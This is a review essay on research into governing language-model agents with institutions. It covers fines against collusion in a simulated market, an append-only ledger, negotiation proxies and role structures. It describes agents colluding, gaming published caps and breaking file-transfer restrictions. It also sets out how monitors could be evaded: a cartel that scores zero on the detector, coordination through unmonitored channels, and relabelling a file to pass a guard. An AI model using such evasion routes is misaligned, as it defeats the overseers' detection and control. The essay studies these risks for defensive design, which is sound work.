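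4. If the detector opens a case, the rules in the manifest select a move in the graph. A second program, the Controller, checks that the manifest contains this move and that the firm is in the right state for it, and then applies the consequence.
5. The market sets prices and profits, and the models update their notes.

The Controller records every move it makes or refuses in a log that programs can add to but not change. Each entry includes the rule, the evidence and a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can check whether a fine followed from the rules in force at the time.

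Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the detector and the Controller to the execution layer of an electronic institution. The main difference is that this institution relies on sanctions, whereas AMELI relies on regimentation. A firm can choose any quantities within its capacity, except during a suspension, when the institution forces its output to zero.

### When is a fine large enough?

The design relies on a condition from the economics of deterrence:

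pS ≥ Δπ

Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty within the monitoring period, and S is the expected loss from that penalty, including fines and any suspension. A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain.

In the auction, buyer 1 could save 15 euros by defaulting on its debt. A 10-euro fine can't satisfy the condition even if the auction house catches every defaulter (p = 1). A 40-euro fine would satisfy it if the auction house caught at least three in eight defaulters, since 0.375 × 40 = 15.

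In the market above, Δπ is about $356 ($1,800 minus $1,444). The three fine rates then require the following chances of detection.

| Fine rate | Loss on a profit of $1,800 | Minimum p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | $630 | 56% |
| 75% | $1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | $1,800 | 20% |

Δπ and S can't be compared directly, because Δπ is a gain per round and S is a total loss. Five rounds of collusion would earn a firm about $1,780 extra, which a single $630 fine would not cancel even if it were certain. A designer therefore has to account for the number of rounds before detection or make the fines repeat. In the experiment, among the runs that had any sanctions, the first took effect around the fifth round on average, and the graph starts with a warning that carries no fine.

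The condition also assumes the agents can estimate p and S. The notices give a penalised firm its fine rate and the total it has paid so far, but describe the monitoring only in general terms, such as "market concentration". A language model therefore has to guess the probability of being caught, or learn it from experience.

### Fewer severe cases and lower profits

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. Firms in the ungoverned condition had no rules about competition. Firms in the "constitutional" condition had a notice in their prompts that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor their decisions. In the third condition, the institution governed the firms.

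The experiments used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small, fast models from 2025, in six configurations. In three configurations the same model ran both competing firms, and in the other three a different model ran each firm. Each configuration had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition across all six.

| Result | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Institution |
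| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation, more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The smallest two-sided p-value a permutation test can give with six pairs is 0.031, which is the value Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report. They also report far smaller p-values that treat each run as a separate observation, but these are less informative because runs of the same configuration share models and prompts.

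The effect of the written prohibition varied by model, which the average does not show. With Grok-4 Fast running both firms, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 under the prohibition, while with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. At 15 runs each, some of this could be chance, but the average does not establish that no model responds to a written rule.

The institution took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. The Controller refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspected coordination had not gone on for long enough. By round 25, one firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028 in fines, faced a penalty rate of 100%, and still had no clean rounds.

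Simple deterrence doesn't explain these numbers, because fines would have been rare if every firm had understood the penalties and found collusion unprofitable. It seems more likely that the firms often drifted towards dividing the market, were fined, and then changed course, or that the detector fined some firms that weren't colluding. Every governed run also remained in at least tier 1.

Profits fell by about $13,000 per run, or 16%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this to both less collusion and the fines themselves, so the drop does not measure how much buyers gained. The roughly 4.7 fines per run would account for less than a tenth of the drop if each were the $200 minimum, and about half if each were $1,442, the largest fine in the published notices.

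### A cartel that would score zero

The detector flags high concentration and high specialisation, and the researchers judge success by the same two measures. The firms changed the conduct that the institution penalised, which is evidence that it influenced them. But the result can't show whether the institution stopped collusion or only the form of collusion it measured.

If the two firms in the example each made 30 units of A and 30 of B, total output of each product would be 60, as in the divided market, so buyers would still pay $70. Each firm would earn $1,500 per round, $56 more than under competition. But concentration would be 0.5 and specialisation 0, both below the competitive values, so this cartel would be classed as tier 0, "no evidence". The detector might still flag it, because one of its signals is that firms' quantities stay close together. Firms could probably avoid that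 by making 35 and 25.

The institution's notices even encourage a penalised firm to diversify across products, which is what the cartel does. Market prices would show whether firms had moved to this kind of collusion, but the published comparison reports only the tiers, the two measures behind them, and profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose testing the institution against deliberate evasion.

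The institution also had the advantage of tuned settings. The researchers tried several candidate rule files on a small number of runs, dropped those that left severe market division in place, tested the best on a second model family, and varied individual settings. They then fixed the rule file and collected new data for the final comparison. The new data protect against choosing a lucky run, but the researchers still fitted the institution to this game and this score. They describe no similar search for the best prohibition.

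It would also be useful to know how the institution works with more than two firms. Concentration depends on every firm in the market, so a firm can look guilty because its rival has left. With two firms this hardly matters, since the remaining firm can start making the other product. With ten firms, deciding whom to fine would be harder.

### Fines or notices?

Agents in the institutional condition paid fines, but they also read much more than agents in the other conditions.

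| What the firm experiences | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads that someone may monitor the market | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reads its own current status | No | No | Yes |
| Reads its rival's status | No | No | Yes |
| Reads how to return to compliance | No | No | Yes |
| Loses money for violations | No | No | Yes |

The three conditions don't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how prominent the fines were, among other things, while choosing the settings, but the final comparison covers only the three complete packages. The notices might produce much of the effect on their own. "Diversify across commodities" is nearly an instruction to score well, and both firms receive their notices at the same time, which could help them start competing together without either fearing it is acting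 alone.

Two extra conditions would help separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. One would show firms the same notices with all the fines set to zero, and the other would deduct the fines from profits without explaining them. If the first reduced collusion nearly as much as the full institution, the fines would matter less than the paper suggests. If the second had little effect, an auction house would know that deducting 10 euros from buyer 1's account is not enough unless the buyer's prompt explains the deduction.

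Some evidence suggests that a rule's wording alone can have a large effect. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) describes a game in which three agents choose how much of their private resources to contribute to a shared target. If they miss the target, a rule determines who suffers. Under one version, the game eliminates the agent with the fewest resources. When the rule's text named the poorest agent as the one to eliminate, a group of GPT-5.1 agents eliminated that agent in 81% of games. When the text didn't identify the loser, they did so in 22% of games, although the payoffs were identical. Over repeated rounds, the agents worked out the hidden rule from who was eliminated, so leaving out the name only delayed the effect.

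The agents didn't respond to the threat by cooperating, and some withheld contributions on purpose so that the poorest agent would be eliminated in their place. Agents can therefore use sanctions against one another. In an auction, for example, a rule that suspended the least active buyer whenever a lot went unpaid might encourage the other buyers to default.

Chen ran 33,924 games with seven groups of models and five such rules. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated in each group by 22 to 58 percentage points. Six groups were safest when nobody suffered until the end of the game, but Gemini 3 Pro was safest when the richest agent was at risk. An institution that works for one model may need retesting when a buyer switches to another.

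### When a written rule is enough

In *Learning to Behave*, a short paper for the information systems conference PACIS, Bojja and E (2026) compared five forms of governance on two Gemini 2.5 agents in a repeated Stackelberg duopoly, a market where one firm moves first and the other responds. Even without governance, the rate of predatory behaviour was only about 13%, which they attribute to the models' instruction training. Announcing norms without consequences worked as "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. This is much like the Cournot experiment's conclusion about written norms.

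Bojja and E report "directional improvements" from combining norms and random enforcement with reasons the agents could understand. The term usually means that the results pointed the right way but weren't statistically clear. The baseline was 13%, which left little room for a larger gain. The combination also carried over to a market the agents hadn't seen before.

They also found that the agents' behaviour settled early and then persisted. This would be a problem for the Cournot institution, where the first sanction arrived around the fifth round. If this pattern holds more generally, an auction house should explain its penalties before the first lot opens, because a buyer already used to paying late may be slow to change.

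The strongest counter-evidence on written rules comes from Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*. A planning agent had a confidential file and needed a specialist to work on it. A specialist at another organisation offered the highest payoff, but the file could not go there without approval or authorised removal of the sensitive content. X ran 384 episodes per condition with four model families:

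- With no rule, the agent broke the restriction in 46 episodes.
- With a brief rule in the prompt, it did so in 27.
- With a detailed rule in the prompt, it did so in none.
- With the best program for blocking forbidden transfers, it also did so in none.

The detailed rule stated that summarising, translating or relabelling the file would not lift the restriction, and that the agent had to use an internal specialist or request approval. Zero violations in 384 episodes does not rule out a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

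This doesn't necessarily contradict the Cournot result. The restriction on the file concerned one identifiable action, and an agent that asked for approval still earned 9 points instead of 10. Market division develops over many rounds, and no single choice of quantities clearly breaks the rule. In the example, competing also reduces a firm's profit by a fifth, which conflicts with the prompt's instruction to maximise profit. The written prohibition also includes an instruction to set quantities that maximise the firm's own profit, so a model might reasonably think it was complying.

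In the auction, the rule "do not open lot 2 until buyer 1 has paid" resembles the rule about the file, and a clear prompt may be enough for most capable models to follow it. A rule against buyers taking turns to win lots cheaply is more like the rule against market division, and would probably need a penalty and a detector that examines many lots.

X also reports a separate experiment on whether agents should be told a limit. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and a program capped each request at 30. When the cap was revealed, some agents that needed less than 30 requested exactly 30. Agents pursuing their own interest did this in 7 of 256 cases when the cap was revealed and in none when it was hidden. For agents pursuing the common good, the figures were 16 and 2. A short instruction to request only what the task needed removed the effect. The numbers are small, but they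 show that publishing a limit can turn it into a target. A notice with the exact threshold for "high concentration" might have the same effect on firms.

### Authority without an automatic penalty

Firms in these markets all have the same role, but an auctioneer has power over buyers and could abuse it. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) put language-model agents in charge of simulated governments, in roles such as treasury, parliament and central bank. They compared three structures, which they stress are stylised and do not represent real countries. The "communist" structure, with 21 agents, concentrates executive authority. The "socialist" one, with 23, has an elected legislature and shared economic planning, and the "federal" one, with 28, separates the branches of government.

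Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 28,112 transcript segments for corruption. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment passed the thresholds. Most cells had ten runs.

| Model in all roles | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
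| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, unless the model already fails in nearly every run. This holds for GPT-5 mini and Claude. Their failure rates varied by 58 and 70 points across structures, while the two models differed by at most 48 points within any one structure. Across the whole table, though, the model matters at least as much. Under the socialist structure, failure rates range from 10% for Claude to 100% for three of the Qwen models.

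The paper suggests that the saturated rows occur because more capable models overwhelm the constraints. This is hard to reconcile with Claude's results, since Claude is much more capable than any of these small Qwen models and has the lowest rate in two of the three columns. It is at least as likely that small models follow their assigned roles less reliably.

The samples are also small. The 95% interval for Claude is 0.3% to 44.5% under the socialist structure and 44.4% to 97.5% under the federal one. The federal government has the most agents, and S P and Kumaraguru acknowledge that longer transcripts give the judge more chances to flag something. Their check on the judge was fairly reassuring. On 200 segments, a majority of human annotators agreed with 82% of the judge's flags, and the judge found 74% of the segments that the humans identified as corrupt. The pattern was similar in further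 runs with GPT-5 mini that removed the political labels.

This study does not test whether sanctions, such as automatic fines, change what agents do. Any oversight comes from other agents, such as courts or auditors, and no program detects violations and imposes a penalty. S P and Kumaraguru state that lightweight safeguards, including a written charter against bribery, reduce risk in some settings, but every row in their table of safeguard tests is marked as not run. The study is best read as evidence that assigning official roles doesn't by itself make agents behave properly, and as weak evidence that the distribution of authority matters.

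### Alignment as institutional design

The Cournot experiment belongs to a larger programme, which Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) set out in a companion paper that is also called *Institutional AI*. Alignment usually means training a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this can't be sufficient for capable agents, for three reasons:

- Training may give a model internal goals that differ from the intended ones.
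- A model pursuing such a goal may treat its safety rules as obstacles and deceive people to get round them.
- Agents that are harmless individually can reach harmful outcomes together, such as collusion.

They therefore propose to treat alignment partly as mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. They look for environments that make compliance a model's best option, rather than prompts that make it comply. Roles, monitoring, rewards and sanctions would sit in a governance graph outside the model and complement training. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the ICML 2026 conference, makes a similar case and includes costly enforcement and cascades of punishment among the failures to expect in societies of agents.

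The Cournot experiment supports the argument about groups, but only for one game. Each firm pursued its assigned goal, and the pair often divided the market. An outside institution reduced this without retraining either model.

It lends much less support to the arguments about hidden goals and deception. The designers had written the agents' goals into the prompts, so they knew that fines would take away what the agents wanted. If an agent's goal is hidden, a designer can't calculate Δπ and may not know what the agent would count as a loss. For example, an agent that cares only about finishing a task might accept any number of fines paid from its user's money. Suspension would probably work on a wider range of agents, since it makes most goals harder to pursue, but the institution used it only 12 times.

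The firms in the game also couldn't conceal evidence, because the detector had every quantity, price and market share. Elsewhere, a deceptive agent would try to lower p by concealing evidence. For example, two bidders could agree on a price through a channel that the auction house doesn't monitor, and no increase in S would help if p were close to zero.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training models on the institution's feedback by rewarding profit after penalties. This might make compliance more of a habit, so that agents needed fewer fines. But the training would reward any strategy that the detector didn't penalise, including the cartel with a score of zero.

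## What does blocking invalid actions guarantee, whichever model acts?

Blocking an invalid action doesn't require the agent's cooperation. The governor of an electronic institution rejects a bid below the minimum whether the buyer is a careful model, a confused one or a script that bids at random. A fine in the Cournot market, by contrast, could change a firm's conduct only if the model running the firm took it into account.

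Designers of electronic institutions have long treated this independence as a feature of the architecture. In *Where Reliability Lives* (August 2026), Timothy Marsden and two colleagues at the company Taniwha AI tested it. They kept one set of rules in place while they damaged, restarted, misled or replaced the agents under it, and checked what still held.

### A settlement with a ledger

The test bed is Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement that the company built. In the version used to test the agents, five inhabitants have standing duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. The researchers reviewed the older literature on electronic institutions only after the experiments.

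Whenever an agent in the simulated world attempts an action, the software checks it against the world's current state. The result does not depend on the agent's beliefs or identity. The software records valid actions in an append-only ledger and rejects invalid ones with a machine-readable reason, such as "already at destination". The ledger also records duties and leases (time-limited reservations of a resource).

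Marsden and colleagues fixed five properties in advance. The right-hand column gives what each would mean in the auction.

| Property | In the auction |
| --- | --- |
| There is a single accepted history | All agents share one record of who leads and who owes money |
| Every invalid act gets a refusal with a stated reason | A bid of 52 euros comes back as "below the minimum" |
| Duties are recoverable from the institution's record alone | If buyer 1's program crashes, its replacement can find out that it owes 60 euros |
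| The ledger never accepts the same work twice | One payment can't settle two lots |
| The ledger never accepts a false claim of completion | "I have paid" fails if no money has arrived |

### Twelve runs with a language model

Most of the evidence comes from scripted agents, which are deterministic programs with stores of beliefs.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Who acted | Runs |
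| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | The institution's rules for weighing evidence | Scripted agents | 341 |
| Damage | Parts of the agents' perception and memory | Scripted agents | 21 |
| Stress | Agents killed mid-task, contradicted or short of resources | Scripted agents | 48 |
| Substitution | The agents' whole decision-making | Language models in 12 runs, scripted agents in 12 | 24 |
| False testimony | What an outside source told the agents | Scripted agents | 21 |

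Only the substitution experiment put language models in the roles, and it used a single model, deepseek-v4-flash, with three runs in each of four situations. The researchers stopped a pilot with another model because it changed the pace of the agents' decisions about sixfold. "Whichever model acts" therefore covers only one language model and several versions of a scripted agent.

Each of the five inhabitants had its own loop of calls to the model. The main results were:

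- The models claimed 2,581 times that they had completed a duty, and none of the claims was false.
- The ledger accepted no work twice in any of the 24 runs.
- In three runs, the researchers killed the program that called the models in the middle of a task. The program saved nothing, so its replacement knew only what the institution told it. It recovered the duties without repeating any accepted work.
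- When a resource was already under lease, the models ran into the lease 1, 1 and 3 times in the three runs and then left it alone. The scripted agents did so 42, 41 and 39 times.

None of the model's 2,581 claims was false, so the ledger never had to reject one, and the result is better evidence about the model than about the ledger. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the fifth property as "held" rather than "load-tested". A model that sometimes reported unfinished work as finished would have tested the ledger better.

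In the lease experiment, the scripted agents tried again after a refusal because they had no code that used refusals. A programmer could have fixed this with a rule to wait until the lease expired. The researchers don't claim that the language models read and understood the refusals, because with three runs they couldn't rule out an effect of the models' slower pace.

The properties also held in the damage experiment, but this is weak evidence about refusals because none of the 21 runs contained an invalid attempt. Without the filter that decided which observations an agent stored as beliefs, the average number of beliefs grew from 817 to about 44,000, and the ledger accepted about 6 acts per run instead of 17.

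### Nine hundred wasted attempts

The ledger had much more to block in the false-testimony experiment. A scripted source told all five inhabitants about a batch of material that had never existed, in a form that would prompt them to act on it. The inhabitants were also scripted, and differed only in how far the researchers had set them to trust the source.

| Setting | What happened to the claim | Futile attempts in each of three runs | Accepted |
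| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting | All five agents adopted it | 961, 837, 877 | 0 |
| No trust check | All five agents adopted it | 884, 992, 897 | 0 |
| Distrusting | The agents rejected it every time | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The ledger refused all 5,455 attempts, including seven that the researchers couldn't fully trace to the false claim. This kept the record correct and protected everyone else from the agents' mistake, but it didn't correct the mistake, and the agents spent the week trying to use something that wasn't there. Only distrust of the source prevented this wasted effort.

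An agent's own guesses could also mislead it. In the stress experiment, the scripted agents had a sleep routine that generated guesses from what they had stored. In each of three runs, an agent acted on a false guess that a delivered batch of ore still needed hauling. The ledger rejected the resulting attempts 813, 835 and 836 times.

The researchers tested whether refusals need better explanations by giving some scripted agents a specific reason and others only a general failure signal. Both groups retried about 40 times, and the ledger accepted more acts from the group with less information (24 against 16), which the researchers could not explain. Since these agents had no code for reading reasons, the result probably doesn't apply to language models, which can read them. The obvious experiment is to give language models both kinds of refusal, and to tell them the same falsehood, but the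 researchers did neither.

An auction house may find it practical to combine refusal with a sanction. A language-model buyer that bids below the minimum hundreds of times pays for every call to the model and takes up the house's computing capacity. The house could suspend a buyer from bidding on a lot after, say, ten refused bids in a row.

### Is the result built in?

Marsden and colleagues raise what they call the tautology objection to their own work. They wrote the software to refuse invalid acts, so their observation that it does so seems to follow from the design.

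They reply that a system may lack a property its designers intended it to have. Designers of a database intend it to keep its data consistent, but only tests show whether it does so under load. They point out that the load was real, since thousands of invalid attempts reached the ledger and restarted agents had an opportunity to repeat finished work in six runs.

This is good evidence that the software works as designed, but it does less to support a claim about all models. The only input the ledger's check takes from the agent is the attempted act, so if the code is correct, the guarantee holds for every model, and no experiment is needed to show it. A run will reveal a fault in the code only if an agent happens to trigger it. Nearly all of the 5,455 refusals concerned the same non-existent batch, so they repeatedly tested a small part of the code.

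A capable agent that gains from a fault would look for one. The researchers say that none of their agents had such an incentive, and that it is an open question whether the institution can resist an agent that searches for a way round it. Such an agent wouldn't need a fault. Buyer 1 could pay by a transfer that it can cancel an hour later, collect the painting, and then cancel the transfer. Each act would be valid when the house checked it.

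The study also varied either the agents or the institution, but never both together. Nobody outside the company can rerun it yet, because the researchers have not released the experiment software. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Taniwha's *Three tools. One thesis* advertises an engine for simulated agents and tools that enforce rules on coding agents. But they wrote down most of their predictions before collecting data and reported the ones that failed, including the comparison where deepseek-v4-flash handled refusals better than their own agents.

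### What the gate believes

Copperhollow is an easy case for a gate because the software that runs the world also records exactly how much ore an agent has hauled. An auction house has to rely on what a bank or the buyer reports.

In the evidence experiments, which had no language models, an institution had to infer the facts. Saboteurs cut the supports in a mine at night, the mine face collapsed days later, and a tribunal decided why. In the first version, the tribunal blamed an innocent inhabitant in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. The researchers then kept the agents and crimes the same but changed one rule, so that each warning about a mine face also recorded the reading it replaced. A warning that had appeared suddenly now led to a closer search for tool marks, and false accusations fell to 4.

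When the researchers removed this information from half or more of the warnings, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102. The number of verdicts stayed the same, and one routine check of the tribunal's health gave a better result than before. An auction house with a faulty payment feed might have the same problem. Its gate would consistently refuse bids from people wrongly listed as defaulters, and the refusal log would look healthy.

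X found a similar weakness with real language models. A guard that relied on the confidential file's label, which the agent could change, let some forbidden transfers through.

### Valid messages and poor bargains

The settlement's rules concern physical facts such as where the ore is. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to negotiation. Its framework runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in 2025 for agents to find one another and delegate tasks. Both standards deal with how messages travel, but neither checks whether a negotiation follows rules.

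The framework adds a proxy between the negotiating agents. A designer describes the negotiation in a file that lists the roles, the message types and the conditions each message must meet. For a sealed-bid auction, one condition is that nobody except the auctioneer receives a bid before the close. The proxy then treats each message in one of three ways:

- It forwards a valid message.
- It returns a message that breaks a rule to its sender, with an error.
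- It forwards a valid but suspicious message with a note attached, for example when an agent makes an offer worse for itself than its last one.

The proxy does something close to what AMELI's governors do, but it checks messages on a current standard. It doesn't depend on any particular negotiation, so a new negotiation needs only a new file.

The file can contain mistakes, and a proxy that follows it faithfully would enforce them on every model equally. In the example for two agents dividing goods, each offer states the share that the sender wants, and one condition is that the two agents' latest demands for any item can't add up to more than 100%. Read literally, this means that if one agent asks for 70% of an item, the other can ask for at most 30%, so it can accept the division or ask for less but can't bargain for more.

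Albayaydh and Zhao report small experiments as well as a design. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. They do best when each takes all of the good it prefers, while splitting both goods equally yields 75% of that value. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each ran 30 negotiations per condition.

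| Model | Condition | Reached a deal | Average value, % of the best possible | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75 | 10 |
| | Fixed message format | 100% | 76 | 15 |
| | Fixed format and proxy | 100% | 78 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76 | 9 |
| | Fixed message format | 100% | 84 | 7 |
| | Fixed format and proxy | 100% | 83 | 6 |

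The average value covers only the negotiations that ended in a deal. The fixed format was enough to bring every negotiation to a deal, but that gain is smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three Llama 3.1 8B conversations counted as failures and found that two had ended in an agreement their software missed.

The proxy hardly changed the average. It made the smaller model's results more consistent, which Albayaydh and Zhao regard as its clearest benefit, but for Llama 4 Scout the change in spread is small enough to be due to chance. They planned to report how often the proxy intervened but give no figure. In their sample code, the proxy checks only one of the two agents, though the full experiment may have used different code.

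Most deals were not far above an equal split. No rule forbids an equal split, so a proxy has no reason to refuse one. The auction experiment shows the same limit more clearly. Three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. In such an auction, a bidder's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it.

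With the proxy running, the right bidder won all 30 auctions for each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. Those bids did no harm because the next bidder's value was only 65. Against a rival bidding 85, a bid of 75 would have lost the item, and against a rival bidding 95, a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss.

Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that a checking layer could catch changes in behaviour when a company replaces its model. It would miss this change, because the proxy can't compare a bid with a valuation that only the bidder knows. They acknowledge that the proxy catches only violations that someone can specify and would miss manipulation in ordinary language.

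Albayaydh and Zhao's first run with Llama 4 Scout also contained a translation error. The program that extracted bids took the first number in the model's reply instead of the last, so when the model numbered its reasoning steps, a step number could become the bid. They found the error and repeated the run.

A third task, in which three agents divided five jobs, failed. The agents agreed in 1 of 24 attempts, and the researchers ran out of computing quota before they could test the structured versions. The researchers also didn't measure the delay the proxy adds.

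### When the gate is another language model

In both systems, ordinary code decides whether to refuse an action. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) uses an equally strict definition but has language models enforce it.

In reinsurance, insurers buy cover against very large losses under contracts called treaties. Dong's model, R-CMASP, represents a reinsurance company as a set of agents with different roles. One interprets the treaty, others estimate storm losses, set the price or check the company's capital, and a governance agent looks for inconsistencies. Outside simulators calculate the losses and the capital required.

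Norms define a set F of permitted combinations of state and action. If `s_t` is the state at step t and `a_t` is what all the agents do together, a compliant system must satisfy

Pr[(s_t, a_t) ∈ F for all t] = 1

With blocking, the agents never take a forbidden action. Dong shows that any set of agents can be made compliant by replacing each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. This works mathematically, but it could be a bad way to run an auction. The nearest permitted bid to 52 euros is 55, so buyer 1 would be bound to a price it never offered. Refusing the bid instead would let the buyer decide what to do next.

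Dong also ran experiments on 500 invented treaties with three random seeds. All the language-model systems used the same model, which the paper doesn't name.

| System | Variation in price | Return on capital | Errors reading treaties | Cases sent to a human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| One language-model agent | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
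| Several agents with governance | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Several agents without governance | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The figures are normalised, so they are useful only for comparing the systems. The full system did best on every measure. Without the governance agent and the agent that refers cases to humans, the others misread treaties slightly more often than a single agent did, which suggests that much of the improvement in reading came from checks on the agents' work. Oddly, more cases went to a human after Dong removed the agent responsible for sending them, and the paper doesn't explain what sent them.

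None of the measures counts broken norms, so the results don't show how close the system came to the probability of 1 in the definition. In the experiments, the capital, portfolio and governance agents enforced the limits as part of their own instructions. Dong reports occasional breaches of capital or portfolio limits when the governance agent was missing, and acknowledges that governance agents aren't guaranteed to eliminate errors such as hallucination and numerical inconsistency. Using a language model to check other language models can improve decisions, but it doesn't provide the guarantee in the formula.

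For some of these norms, the guarantee would be easy to add. The simulators already calculate the company's solvency ratio, so a few lines of code could block any quote that took it below the legal minimum. But a few lines of code can't determine whether an exclusion for "storm surge" also covers flooding. For that, a second model or a person is probably the best check available.

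## Do designed roles and structures help or hinder groups of language models?

A specification that blocks every invalid action can still make a group worse at its work, because it also determines who does what, who reviews whom and who makes the final decision. A bad choice about any of these wastes effort or causes the group to overlook good ideas. Researchers disagree about whether designers should make these choices for language models at all.

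Some people, including Dignum and Dignum, think that groups of language models fail because they lack organisation. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) cites a study of 1,642 records of multi-agent runs, in which common failures came from the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. According to *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2026), models report too much and comply with any instruction. To correct this, the paper uses a prompt to give the team a structure, and some of the structures it tried reduced communication and made teams more efficient.

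In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) argues that fixed roles copy a human limitation. People need retraining to change jobs, so firms keep them in one position. A language model can be an architect in one task and an analyst in the next without retraining. If she is right, the role definitions in a MOISE file may hinder the agents that adopt them.

### What sixteen agents did without assigned roles

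Dochkina gave groups of 4 to 256 agents invented business and technical tasks at four levels of difficulty. Third-level tasks cover at least three fields and have 10 to 20 steps that depend on one another, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Fourth-level tasks add stakeholders with conflicting interests and have no single correct answer. She used eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. A separate model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of these grades divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1. She reports more than 25,000 runs, although the three series she lists add up to 20,810.

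She tried eight coordination schemes and gives detailed results for four.

| Scheme | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it works | Quality, 8 agents | Quality, 16 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent, when its turn comes | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
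| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | What the others intend to do | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | Each agent, all at the same time | Who did what in earlier tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

Sequential beat Shared by 44% in groups of eight running GPT-4.1 mini on the two hardest levels. It beat Coordinator by 14% in groups of 16 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the third level, so the two percentages come from different models and tasks. Coordinator also beat Shared by 27%, so central control worked much better than near-total freedom. Sequential, the best scheme, was in between, since the designer fixed the order of turns but the agents chose their roles and could decline to take part.

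The 14% advantage doesn't measure what a group gains by dropping roles, because Sequential and Coordinator also differ in what their agents can see. Agents under a coordinator work in parallel and don't see each other's results, while the last agent in a sequence reads up to fifteen finished contributions. Dochkina attributes the advantage mostly to this information.

She has a more direct test, in which eight agents either kept fixed roles or chose their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both scored 0.574 with fixed roles. When the agents chose their own, Claude's score rose 3.5% to 0.594 and GLM-5's fell nearly 10% to 0.519. She concludes that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles, and that weaker ones need a rigid structure. Two models are too few to locate such a threshold. GLM-5 still did 12% better under Sequential than under Coordinator, which suggests that reading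 finished work helps even a model that chooses its roles badly.

She also reports that eight agents gave themselves 5,006 different role names, and treats this as a sign that they reinvented their specialism for each task. But the agents may have changed only their titles, since the count doesn't show whether agents with different titles did different work. No people graded the solutions, which she lists as the first limitation.

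### A manager who can send work back

Most experiments on hierarchy change the prompts, roles and message routes together. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tried to change only one link, which they describe in the vocabulary of MOISE+. A researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager produce a business report on a gaming laptop from its specifications and customer reviews. In the flat team, the manager has permission to comment. In the hierarchical team, the manager can reject a piece of work and oblige its author to revise it, at most twice per run. Both teams reported on the same 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles, and five models scored every report from 1 to 5.

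The flat team's reports were slightly more useful (4.72 against 4.62) and slightly clearer, and they had the higher overall score for 28 of the 43 laptops. The two teams got the technical specifications right about equally often. The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. The difference in usefulness is small, but the obligation to revise raised the cost by about half and improved nothing that Agachan and colleagues measured.

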